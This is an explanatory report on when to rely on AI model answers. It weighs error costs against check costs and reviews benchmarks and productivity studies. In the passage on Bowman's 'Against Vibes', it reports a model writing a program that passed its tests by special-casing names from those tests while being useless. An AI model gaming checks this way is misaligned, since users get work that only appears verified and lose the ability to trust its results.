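# When to rely on an AI model's answer

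## What it means to rely on a model's answer

A large language model is a program that responds to requests in ordinary language with text, code, calculations or interpretations of images. People use these models, the best known of which are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to look up facts, draft letters, write software and solve technical problems. Some of the answers are wrong, and the errors are usually hard to spot from reading the answer alone, so users have to decide whether to use an answer as it stands, check it first or look elsewhere. Psychologists and engineers studied the same decision for autopilots and factory controllers long before chatbots existed.

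Whether to rely on a model can depend on the question. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, of a kind that typically takes a world expert about a day or less. With web search and code execution, the model got 49 right, at an average cost of under three dollars. One problem was to calculate the Page time for a particular theoretical model of a black hole, which is roughly when information starts to come out of the black hole. A co-author of the paper behind the problem needed about a day to adapt the old calculation. The graders at first marked several more answers wrong, but then found that the errors were in the experts' own solutions.

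*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests models on elementary tasks, such as looking at a photograph of coffee mugs and counting those in front that have no steam rising from them. It has 136 families of tasks, with four closely related prompts in each. A model's score is the chance that sixteen answers, four to each prompt, would all be right. This is a strict measure, because one wrong answer in sixteen fails the family. On the families that test vision, GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9%, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 90.2%. Over the whole test, GPT-6 Astra's individual answers were right 96.8% of the time, which is close to its physics score.

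So whether to rely on the model's answer also depends on how hard it is to check. Anybody can count the mugs within a minute, so it would be careless to pass on the model's count without looking. The few people who can redo the black hole calculation will need a day and may make mistakes themselves, so a physicist who needs the number has good reason to take the model's.

### Reliance and trust

Relying on a model's answer means acting on it, such as by running the code it wrote, citing a case it named or taking a tablet it recommended. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See distinguished this behaviour from trust, which is an attitude, and argued that trust guides reliance without fully determining it. An operator may trust a machine but lack the time to engage it, and a clerk with a deadline may use a chatbot's answer despite distrusting it.

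The two opposite mistakes had names before language models. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called overrelying on automation "misuse" and neglecting it "disuse". Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that would have helped them.

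The usual terms for relying on an AI model too much or too little are over-reliance and under-reliance. Over-reliance is acting on a model's answer when it is wrong, or when rejecting or checking it would have been the better policy. Under-reliance is rejecting or redoing an answer when using it would have been the better policy. By the first definition, acting on a wrong answer is over-reliance even if accepting answers unchecked was the better policy. Suppose somebody accepts a model's release dates for a thousand films and ten are wrong. Each of the ten is a case of over-reliance, yet looking up all thousand might have wasted a week. Somebody deciding beforehand doesn't know which dates are wrong, so they can only choose a policy for the whole set.

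Most experiments measure reliance one answer at a time, and even that is difficult. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of people making decisions with AI advice. Ten of them compared only the advice with the final decision, so participants were counted as relying appropriately even if they already had the right answer and the model merely confirmed it. Another ten recorded the participant's own answer first, then measured what happened when the model disagreed. Trust ratings did not solve the problem, because people can rate a system highly simply for agreeing with them.

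In this report, the alternative is whoever or whatever would do the task if the model did not, which could be the user, a colleague, an expert, a search engine, or nobody. A check is any procedure, such as running a program, that gives evidence of whether an answer is right without relying on the model's own assurance. Asking the model whether it is sure is therefore not a check. A hallucination is a false statement or invented source that a model presents as fact.

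### Why a model can be excellent at one task and wrong on the next

A language model learns from a vast body of text and images that covers some kinds of task well and others sparsely. Where coverage is sparse, the model has to fill in from the nearest examples, and a small change in a question can move it from a well-covered task to a sparsely covered one without any sign that the user would notice. The economist Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, pictures a bridge whose pylons are the tasks that the model has mastered. In his formula, the uncertainty of an answer at distance *a* from one pylon and *b* from the next is *ab*/(*a* + *b*). The uncertainty is zero at the pylons and highest midway between them, and it is four times as great in the middle of an eight-metre span as in the middle of a two-metre one.

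If the bridge alternates two-metre and eight-metre spans, the average span is five metres. But somebody walking across spends four fifths of the distance on the long spans, so the span underfoot averages 6.8 metres over the walk. Gans concludes that an average score can make a model look safer than its users will find it. This assumes that their tasks are spread evenly along the bridge. People probably ask most about the subjects that the training text covers best, which would reduce the effect, but they still wouldn't know which span they are on.

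Measurements support this unevenness. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, a model's failure on one prompt only weakly predicted failure on the other three in the same family. Human intuition about difficulty was misleading, because the models tended to do better on the kinds of task where people did worse. Across 19 kinds of task, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and found it easy to count objects, which the models often got wrong. Switching models may not help much. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) compared six AI systems and found less variation between systems than between capabilities.

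The wording of an answer is also a poor guide to its reliability. An orderly, well-phrased explanation used to be some evidence of care or knowledge, because a human writer generally needed one of these to produce it. A language model writes fluently whatever the content. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, warn that users mistake stylistic polish for reliability. Within a week of ChatGPT's release, the programmers' forum Stack Overflow received thousands of wrong answers that read like correct ones. Experts had to vet them one by one, and the company banned generated answers.

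### How the criteria arose

In December 2022, when ChatGPT was days old, language models seemed suited to three kinds of task. The reasoning was that training rewarded plausible text and gave the model no source of truth. A model was therefore useful when the user could easily check the answer, such as when finding a bug in a program; when truth was irrelevant, as in fiction; or when the training text happened to contain a source of truth, as in translation, since the web holds many pages in more than one language. By the same reasoning, a chatbot was a bad choice for health questions and education, and it was far from obvious that people would soon use one for learning or in place of a search engine.

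People quickly took to asking ChatGPT for information. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study* reports that seeking information made up 24% of ChatGPT conversations in 2025, up from 14% a year earlier, when the service had more than 700 million weekly users. About one message in ten involved tutoring, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* (2026) still reports information-seeking among the leading uses.

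Models have become more accurate as well as more popular, though popularity isn't evidence of accuracy. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of questions correctly on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall that leaves out questions that had become too easy. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 67, so it answered about 12 questions in 100 wrongly. That error rate is acceptable for looking up many everyday facts but too high for a legal brief.

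The physics results also make the third entry on the 2022 list look too narrow. As far as Chandra and colleagues know, none of the answers to their problems was public, but GPT-6 Astra still solved 46 of the 50 without web search. The model evidently learned formulas and methods from its training text and could apply them to new problems. Of the entries on the list, the one about easy checking has held up best.

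In late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 was new, Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton business school, published a longer list in his newsletter One Useful Thing. It included work that AI does better than people, which he expected to be the fastest-growing category. A related entry, limited to cases where the model's failures would not make matters worse, compared the model with the "Best Available Human", the best person the user can actually reach. Mollick thus took into account who would otherwise do the job, whereas the 2022 list was about whether a model could be right.

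In May 2025 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that an error-prone model helps if verifying its output takes less time than doing the work (quoted in Willison 2025). His example was searching for a product that meets a set of specifications, which may take an afternoon even though confirming that a product fits takes a minute.

In March 2026, the British civic-technology charity mySociety published *How can we tell when AI is actually the right tool*, which presents a grid with the effort of producing a solution without AI on one axis and the effort of verifying a solution on the other.

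| | Cheap to produce without AI | Expensive to produce without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to verify** | Small benefit, which may grow with scale: letters, summaries | Large benefit: much programming |
| **Expensive to verify** | Leave it to a person: a site on legislation whose users need accuracy above all | Break the check into smaller checks: membership lists of parliamentary groups |

The charity wanted to collect membership lists from dozens of websites and feared that a model would invent members of parliament, so it wrote code to confirm that each extracted name appeared on the relevant site.

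The grid, however, has no place for a task that the model does better than the person. When a task takes little effort to do but a lot to check, mySociety advises giving it to a human, because people more or less check their work as they produce it. But the physicists whose reference solutions contained errors were presumably checking their work in this way too.

Also in March 2026, Bowman's *Against Vibes* proposed an account with three factors. The first is the effort of stating the task in a prompt, compared with doing it directly. The second is the effort of verifying the result, compared with verifying a person's work. The third is how much the task depends on its product and how much on the process. Bowman, who does research on software, spent eight hours prompting Claude Opus 4.6 for a program that he could have written in 300 to 400 lines. The result passed the tests he had given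 it but was useless, partly because it made special cases of names that occurred in those tests. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the anecdote doesn't settle what a model can do now. But stating the task still takes effort, which the earlier lists left out. An expert with exact requirements may take longer to explain them than to meet them.

A user who does not know the answer to a query can sometimes verify a model's reply only by repeating the search, which makes the model's work a waste. Bowman goes too far in claiming that this is always so. Narayanan's product is a counterexample, and so is Bowman's own case of a software package whose name he had forgotten.

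These lists give four grounds for relying on an answer. The model may do the task better than the alternative (superiority). Checking the answer may take less effort than doing the work (checkability). The model may be good enough at one part of the task while a person or another program does the rest (competence at a part). Or errors may not matter (harmless errors). The first three grounds require evidence about the model and the task, while the fourth requires only considering what would happen if the answer were wrong.

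### When errors do not matter

Errors are harmless when the user discards wrong answers with almost no effort, or when the task has no wrong answers. Brainstorming nearly meets both conditions. The more ideas there are, the better the best one is likely to be, and Mollick notes in One Useful Thing that most people tire after a few while a model can supply hundreds. When he is stuck on a sentence, he asks for fifteen rewrites of a line or thirty possible endings and picks one, so the bad options take only the time he spends reading them.

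Relying on a model can also make people's writing more alike. Ibrahim and colleagues cite randomized experiments in which writers with a model's help produced less diverse ideas and drifted towards similar phrasings, even after they had stopped using it. One person's list of ideas can be long and varied and still resemble the lists of everyone else who used a model. This hardly matters for a birthday speech, but a magazine that wants distinctive stories should worry about it.

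A model helping with fiction is expected to make things up, but only what the writer wants invented. A novelist who asks it when gas lighting reached Vienna is asking a factual question, and readers may notice if the answer is wrong.

A word on the tip of the tongue does have a right answer, which the user already knows and will recognise. Bowman asked a model to "install that x11 fake gui thing", and it worked out which package he meant, what his operating system called it and how to install it. Bowman could see at a glance whether the one-line command was right. A wrong guess does no harm as long as the user notices the mistake before acting on it. This check doesn't work for somebody who never knew the word, because they can only judge whether a suggestion sounds plausible, and models are very good at producing plausible suggestions.

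Mollick also lists reports that nobody reads, where an error does no harm. But he warns that people misjudge which documents these are, and gives performance reviews as an example of work that means something only when a human does it. Harmless output can also become harmful in large quantities. One generated objection to a planning application causes little trouble, but mySociety points out that thousands could overwhelm a system built on the assumption that objecting takes some effort.

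### When the process is the point

For some tasks, even a perfect answer is no reason to use the model. Bowman observes that students write programs to compute factorials in order to learn, not because more such programs are needed. The same holds for the physics problems, some of which would until recently have made good first projects for new researchers. Chandra and colleagues now think it appropriate to assign them only on the clear understanding that the aim is to work through the problem. By the definition above, a student who hands in the model's correct solution has over-relied on it, because rejecting the answer would have been the better policy.

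A student can still use a model to learn, for example by asking it to explain a step and then doing the next step alone. Mollick allows that a model may help with parts of the process, but he denies that reading a summary amounts to reading the book, or that watching a model solve a problem teaches a person to solve it.

Process also matters when the owner can't learn what they need to know from the finished product. For example, a company may forbid its engineers to contribute to open-source projects to limit its legal risks over intellectual property, but it couldn't tell from their code whether they had obeyed. The harder case is junior programmers, who write a lot of dull, easily verified code. That work should go to a model if cost and checkability are the only tests, but writing it is also how junior programmers become senior ones. An employer who compares only the price of the code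 will overlook this training and may not notice the loss for years.

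## Weighing the cost of an error against the cost of a check

When errors do matter, somebody with a task can do the work without the model, use the model's answer unchecked, or check the answer before using it. Which of these is cheapest depends on how often the model and the alternative are right, what a mistake costs and how good the check is. It helps to give these quantities letters:

| Symbol | Meaning |
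|---|---|
| *p* | chance that the model is right |
| *q* | chance that the alternative is right |
| *L* | loss from an undetected error |
| *w* | cost of doing the work without the model |
| *c* | cost of asking the model |
| *v* | cost of a check |
| *d* | detection rate, the share of wrong answers that the check catches |

The comparison needs a single unit, such as minutes of working time. An hour's work then counts as 60, and a mistake that takes two working days to fix counts as about 1,000. To keep the formulas short, we assume that the check never rejects a right answer and that a person who catches an error then does the work themselves.

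### The decision rule

| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Do it oneself | *w* + (1 − *q*)*L* |
| Use the answer unchecked | *c* + (1 − *p*)*L* |
| Check the answer first | *c* + *v* + (1 − *p*)*d*[*w* + (1 − *q*)*L*] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L* |

People who do the work themselves put in the full effort and still risk a mistake, which happens with probability 1 − *q*. People who use the answer unchecked only have to ask, but they bear the loss whenever the model is wrong. The third formula is longer because a check may catch a wrong answer or miss it. With probability (1 − *p*)*d* the check catches the error, and the person then has to do the work, with the same risk of a mistake as anyone who does it themselves. With probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) the check misses the error, and the loss is *L*.

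Checking differs from unchecked use in only two respects. It costs *v* every time, and each error it catches replaces a loss of *L* with a cost of *w* + (1 − *q*)*L*, which saves *qL* − *w*. Catches happen with probability (1 − *p*)*d*, so a check pays when

*v* < (1 − *p*)*d*(*qL* − *w*).

If *qL* is smaller than *w*, even a free and perfect check is worthless under these assumptions, because redoing the work costs more than leaving the mistake uncorrected.

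To decide whether to use the model at all, the user also has to compare both policies with doing the work themselves. Unchecked use has a lower expected cost than doing the work when (*q* − *p*)*L* < *w* − *c*. This holds for any loss if the model is at least as accurate as the person and costs less, but only for losses below (*w* − *c*)/(*q* − *p*) if the person is more accurate.

### Three worked cases

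In all three cases the work takes an hour and asking the model takes a minute, so *w* = 60 and *c* = 1.

In case (a), an accountant needs a spreadsheet formula for a client's report, and a mistake would waste two days. Testing the formula on last year's figures takes ten minutes and catches 80% of errors. In case (b), the accountant wants the same formula for their own rough plan, and a mistake would waste less than two hours. In case (c), an engineer has to change a billing system they have maintained for years. They are right 99% of the time, but a mistake would waste a month's work. Reading through the model's version takes 40 minutes and catches only 20% of errors.

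| | (a) | (b) | (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| *q* | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| *v* | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| *d* | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| *L* | 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Cost of doing it oneself | 160 | 70 | **160** |
| Cost of using it unchecked | 51 | **6** | 501 |
| Cost of checking first | **27.4** | 14.8 | 442.6 |

The accountant should check the formula for the client but use the one for the plan without checking it. The cases differ only in how much time a mistake would waste, and checking is worthwhile once that exceeds about 344 minutes.

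In case (c), the engineer should do the work without asking the model. Checking the model's answer takes 58 minutes less on average than using it unchecked, but still far longer than doing the work directly. Using the model would become the faster option if the check caught more than about 77% of errors, or if the model were slightly better. At *p* = 0.985, using the answer unchecked would take 151 minutes on average, compared with the engineer's 160. When the loss from an error is this large, a few percentage points of accuracy determine which option is best, so the engineer needs figures for *p* and *q* from tests on similar work rather than an impression. The values of *v* and *d* depend on the kind of task.

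Estimating seven quantities before every question is impractical, and in case (b) the answer isn't worth ten minutes of estimating. It makes more sense to do the calculation once for each kind of task. Narayanan, whom Willison quotes, similarly advises people to settle on particular uses with known benefits and risks and repeat them, because people who turn to AI whenever they feel like it are unlikely to think through the risks.

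### Simpler versions of the rule

The blog mathspp reports a shorter equation from the blogger Orson Peters. The cost of using a language model is the cost of the query, plus the cost of verifying the answer, plus the cost of a bad answer times the chance of getting one. A bad answer is one that is incorrect or irrelevant. Including relevance is useful because a true answer to a slightly different question still leaves the work undone, so it should count as a failure in *p*.

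mathspp describes the cost of a bad answer as that of turning to another method. On that reading, Peters's equation is the formula for checking with *d* = 1, so the check catches everything. This makes little difference in case (a), where the estimate falls from 27.4 to 19. In case (c) it falls from 442.6 to 49, and the engineer would choose a policy that costs nearly three times as much as doing the work.

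*The Futzing Fraction*, by Glyph, counts only time. It adds up the minutes spent writing the prompt, waiting for the model and checking its output, converts the model's price into minutes too, and compares the total with the time a person would need unaided. This method suits users who keep asking until they get a right answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability *P*, independently of the others, they need 1/*P* attempts on average. Suppose each attempt takes 16 minutes and half of them succeed. A right answer then takes 32 minutes on average, so the model saves time on a task that would take a person an hour, but not on one that would take 20 minutes. The calculation again assumes that the user recognises a right answer on sight.

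### What the formula leaves out

Real checks sometimes reject right answers, for instance when a test is itself faulty. If these false alarms affect a share *f* of right answers, they add *pf*[*w* + (1 − *q*)*L*] to the expected time lost, because the person redoes work that was already correct. In case (a), a false-alarm rate of 10% adds 15.2 minutes, and the check is still worthwhile. Above about 15.5%, the accountant would do better to use the formula unchecked.

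**Irreversible losses.** Expected cost is an average, so it is a sensible guide only for somebody who can absorb the losses and carry on. A company that takes a 1% risk of bankruptcy in each of a hundred decisions has about a 37% chance of surviving them all, however good the average looks. For losses of this kind, it is safer to set a ceiling on the chance of an undetected error first, then pick the policy with the lowest expected cost that stays below it. With a ceiling of one in a thousand, no policy in case (c) qualifies, since even the engineer is wrong one time in a hundred. The remaining options are to find a better check or leave the system alone. If nobody can say how large the loss might be, the formula gives no definite result.

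The person who decides whether to check may not be the one harmed by a mistake. Suppose an error wastes 1,000 minutes in total, but only 100 of them are the author's. An author who counts only their own time is in case (b) and skips the check, but counting everyone's time makes it case (a), where skipping the check wastes about 24 minutes on average.

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, describes scientific publishing in similar terms. Writing a plausible paper used to take expertise and months of work, which discouraged some unreliable papers. AI has made writing much easier without making verification much easier, and each reader who wants to verify a paper has to reconstruct its argument. If fifty readers each spend ten minutes on a check that the author could have done once, the author saves ten minutes and the readers spend 500. Ma doubts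 that better models will solve this by themselves, since paper mills can go on using bad ones. Ma proposes that authors publish a map of their claims, evidence and assumptions alongside the paper, which would take them some effort but lower *v* for everyone else.

A thousand separate answers at *p* = 0.95 will contain about 50 errors. If somebody instead builds a single answer into a program and runs it a thousand times, there is a 95% chance that none of the results are wrong and a 5% chance that they all are. The expected number of wrong results is the same, but one check at the start covers every later use, so *L* grows with the number of uses while *v* does not. In case (b), the check becomes worthwhile once the accountant plans to use the formula four times. This is a reason to be stricter with templates, code and standing instructions than with single replies.

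### Choosing which answers to check

The formula also treats every answer as equally likely to be right. Somebody with 500 answers and time to verify 50 would do better to check the doubtful ones, if they can easily identify them. In case (a), the rule means checking any answer with less than about a 98.5% chance of being right and accepting the rest.

*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) works out this problem for a user who has a score that is easy to get and a check that takes much more effort. The score might come from a second program, or from asking the model several times and seeing whether its replies agree. The check might be an expert's line-by-line inspection. The user can accept or reject each answer on the score alone, or run the check.

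The best policy is to accept, reject or check each answer, whichever has the lowest expected cost. Suppose that accepting a wrong answer costs ten times as much as the expensive check, and rejecting a right one costs five times as much. If the score *s* is the probability that the answer is right, accepting costs 10(1 − *s*) and rejecting costs 5*s*, against 1 for the check. The user should therefore accept answers that score above 0.9, reject those below 0.2 and check the rest. Unlike the formula above, this policy accounts for false rejections.

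The thresholds are correct only if the score is calibrated, which means 90% of the answers scoring 0.9 are right. Even a calibrated score can be useless. If a model is right 80% of the time and the program gives every answer 0.8, the score is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which answers are more likely to be right. A useful score must also often be close to 0 or 1.

Few scores are calibrated in practice, so Kiyani and colleagues also designed a procedure that adjusts the two thresholds as results come in. The user sets limits on the share of wrong answers accepted and the share of right answers rejected. The procedure occasionally sends even a high-scoring answer to the expensive check, because mistakes among the accepted answers would otherwise go undetected. On mathematics problems and puzzles, it was nearly as accurate as running the expensive check on every answer, and it used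 far fewer of those checks.

A score that works on easy questions may be too high on hard ones. The method in Hajihashemi and Shen's *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) therefore uses several cheap checkers and learns from experience which to consult. It was more accurate and cheaper than any single checker on mathematics, logic and factual questions. Both methods assume that the expensive check is always right, so if an office's final check is a tired colleague, the colleague's mistakes would distort its thresholds.

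### Relying on the right answers

When a person and a model disagree, it also matters which of the model's answers the person accepts. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which they go with the model. They compare this with the level an ideal decision-maker would choose given the same information, and measure the shortfall by lost payoff rather than the number of mistakes, so a wrong choice between two nearly equal options counts for little.

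Suppose a person and a model disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, so exactly one of them is right each time, and the model is right on 60. Someone who could always tell who was right would side with the model 60 times and score 100. Someone who sides with the model on 60 questions picked at random relies on it the right number of times but scores only about 52, which is worse than the 60 they would get by always siding with the model. Guo and colleagues call what this person loses "discrimination loss", as opposed to the "reliance loss" that comes from siding with the model too often or too rarely.

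They then reanalysed earlier experiments. In one, people answered multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test with a model that was about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that the model's explanations had made people rely on it too much. People did side with the model more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance very little. Their performance suffered mostly because they accepted the wrong answers, so they needed help telling which answers were bad, and a general warning to trust the model less would have helped them little.

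In another experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with a model's help. The model was so much better at this than they were that they would have done better by always following its answer. Even an ideal decision-maker who had the model's answer would have gained only slightly from also hearing a person's opinion. Having a person review the answer is a poor check when that person is worse at the task than the model.

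### How people misjudge the costs

The clearest evidence that people misjudge this trade-off comes from a trial with tools that are now long out of date. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers to work on large, mature projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI allowed. Most programmers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

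The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Economists and machine-learning experts were even less accurate, forecasting savings close to 40%. The programmers misjudged what the model contributed rather than time in general, since their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with how long the tasks took.

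Screen recordings give some idea of where the time went. With AI, the programmers wrote less code and searched less, but they spent time prompting the model, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its work. Working without AI was also a strong alternative for them because they knew their projects intimately, and the slowdown was greater on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings and thought people new to a project might well save time.

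METR, the research organisation behind the trial, began a second one in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI now cut the time by 18% for the returning programmers and 4% for the new ones, though the uncertainty range for each estimate includes zero. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that both estimates are probably too low because many programmers no longer wanted to take part if it meant working without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

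METR's more recent evidence points to larger gains. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, though the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". So the slowdown of early 2025 is no guide to how current models affect programmers' speed. The gap between the programmers' perceived and measured speed is still a reason to time some work rather than rely on impressions.

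People can also overestimate *w*, the cost that the model saves them. In a separate survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but the medians on its three measures of how much more valuable the work had become were only 1.4 to 2 times. One explanation is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. If a model takes ten minutes to make a dashboard that would have taken a researcher a day, but the dashboard wasn't worth a day's work, the model hasn't saved the researcher a day. For such tasks, *w* should be no more than the task is worth.

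Inside a company, people who use AI may overlook the time their colleagues spend checking the work. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied records of coding, meetings and project work from 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. AI agents, which carry out whole programming tasks, made coding more productive, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. Colleagues took longer to review the code, wrote more comments and sent a larger share of it back. A programmer who counts only their own time savings will overestimate what the firm gains.

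### Checks that are not worth their price

Models increasingly have to make the same decision, for example when one agent hands work to another. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested seven models in 324 simulated collaborations with an unreliable partner. The rules and prices were fully specified, so the researchers could calculate the best choice exactly. In 74 of the scenarios, a model could pay to test part of its partner's work before starting, and in 32 of these the best choice was to skip the test.

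Six of the seven models often bought the test even when it wasn't worth its cost. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 26 of the 32 scenarios and Claude Sonnet 5 in 29. In one scenario, about an archive, the test cost 0.30 and reduced later losses by only 0.046. Of the 108 unnecessary tests, 61 would have been worthless even if free, because no result could have changed what the model should do next. The seventh model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made the best choice at every stage in 314 of the 324 scenarios.

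Besides buying every test, a model can err by passing up useful information. Claude Haiku 4.5 skipped 8 of the 42 tests that were worth buying. Claude Sonnet 5 readily bought explicit tests but overlooked chances to learn about its partner by giving it a job and seeing how it went. In seven matched pairs of scenarios, it bought the useful test every time but never chose the division of work that would have given it similar information.

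Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities in 24 of the scenarios, so the models didn't have to estimate the partner's reliability. This helped less than one might expect. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones.

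## Testing whether the model beats the available alternative

The decision rule compares *p*, the chance that the model is right, with *q*, the chance that the alternative is right. To test whether the model is better, the user has to decide who the actual alternative is, give the model and the alternative the same task, and mark both by the same standard.

### Choosing the alternative

A physicist who needs an answer by Friday should compare the model with whichever colleague could attempt the problem by then, because the best expert in the world is rarely available. Chandra and colleagues estimate that before modern AI agents, only a few experts could have solved their black hole problem. Most of them would have needed several days, because they would first have had to reconstruct the earlier calculation. An expert on black holes would also be little help with the problems about fluid flow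 or bacteria.

The alternative can change within hours. A parent with a feverish child on a Sunday night may have to choose between a model, a search engine and a long wait on the phone, but on Monday morning they can see a doctor. The model is equally accurate on both days, but the case for using it is stronger on Sunday night.

When no one else can answer the question, the alternative to the model's answer is no answer, which can be the better option. A forager with no expert to ask can leave the mushrooms where they are, so a model that identifies 95% of species correctly is still not good enough to justify eating them.

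The alternative may also be another model. On the same fifty physics problems, with web search, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3, whose weights anyone can download, solved 27 and 21. A general ranking won't always identify the best model for a given job. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* uses an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many tests into one scale. GPT-6 Astra came first overall and set a record in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

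### How models compare with professionals

The physics result is strong evidence that GPT-6 Astra outperforms physicists on this test, even though no separate group of physicists took it. The people who supplied the problems also supplied the solutions, often by adapting calculations from their own recent papers. This gave them an advantage over anyone else, yet they still made mistakes that GPT-6 Astra did not. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the best agents now match world experts at concrete calculations, but they don't extend this conclusion to physics research as a whole. In their experience, agents are bad at switching to a related but easier problem when the original is too hard, and agents asked for new problems dwell on details that a physicist might find dull.

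The graders in that study marked only final answers, whereas *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used marking schemes that cover each part of a problem. It includes 63 problems that require deriving a published result and 43 that require working out what follows when the theoretical conditions change. Five models got between 49% and 68% of the first group entirely right, and between 19% and 74% of the second group when working without references. Tools helped four of the models with the second group, but conceptual errors and missing arguments remained. The two studies used different problems, so the marking may explain only part of the gap between their results. Still, a physicist has weaker grounds for relying on a model for a derivation than for a number alone.

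The best-known comparison for office work is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which built tasks from the work of professionals in 44 occupations, who had 14 years' experience on average. Experts compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. The best model of the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in just under half the comparisons, and scores were rising roughly linearly. Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) later had workers in the relevant jobs make over 17,000 evaluations across more than 3,000 text-based tasks. They found that performance was high and improving quickly across a wide range of tasks, rather than surging in a few.

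A model's overall score depends partly on which tasks the test's designers chose. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval for selecting fields by their share of the economy. Their own test has 206 tasks from fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most, including chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering, so a software company should give that result more weight than the overall ranking.

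Freelance projects are a harder test, because the standard is whether a paying client would accept the work. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 such projects, including architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that they came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total. Human judges compare the agent's work on each project with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent equalled or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index launched, and that Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%. On most projects, a client would still have done better to hire the freelancer.

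Whether a model matches human designers can depend heavily on how their work is judged. In Contra Labs' *Frontier Design Benchmark* (2026), which comes from a marketplace for freelancers, people voted blind between pairs of designs made for real client briefs. Human designs won 74% of their votes and Claude Fable 5.2's won 73%, a difference well within the margin of error. An unreleased system listed as Gestalt won 90%. But people may prefer a design that the client could not use without further work, so winning a vote is easier than producing a design the client would accept.

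Epoch AI has compared models with its own staff. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) marked the models' work by the criteria they would apply to an employee's. The eleven tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues count this as failure, since they would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces if a person had submitted it. The models were better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that call for judgment. When asked for a chart in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 produced one too cluttered to read easily, even though it had many examples to follow.

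In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models, and again none of the six met the employee standard. However, the exercise leaves out some work that models do well. Hong and colleagues had removed the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 usually managed it at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The employee standard is also demanding, and a small charity without a designer might be glad to have the cluttered chart.

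### How models compare with researchers

Models have done much worse when they had to come up with the idea themselves. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way to further train a language model. Each had 3,000 GPU hours and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with a human-designed method from a recent paper that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but this fell to 15% after accounting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance.

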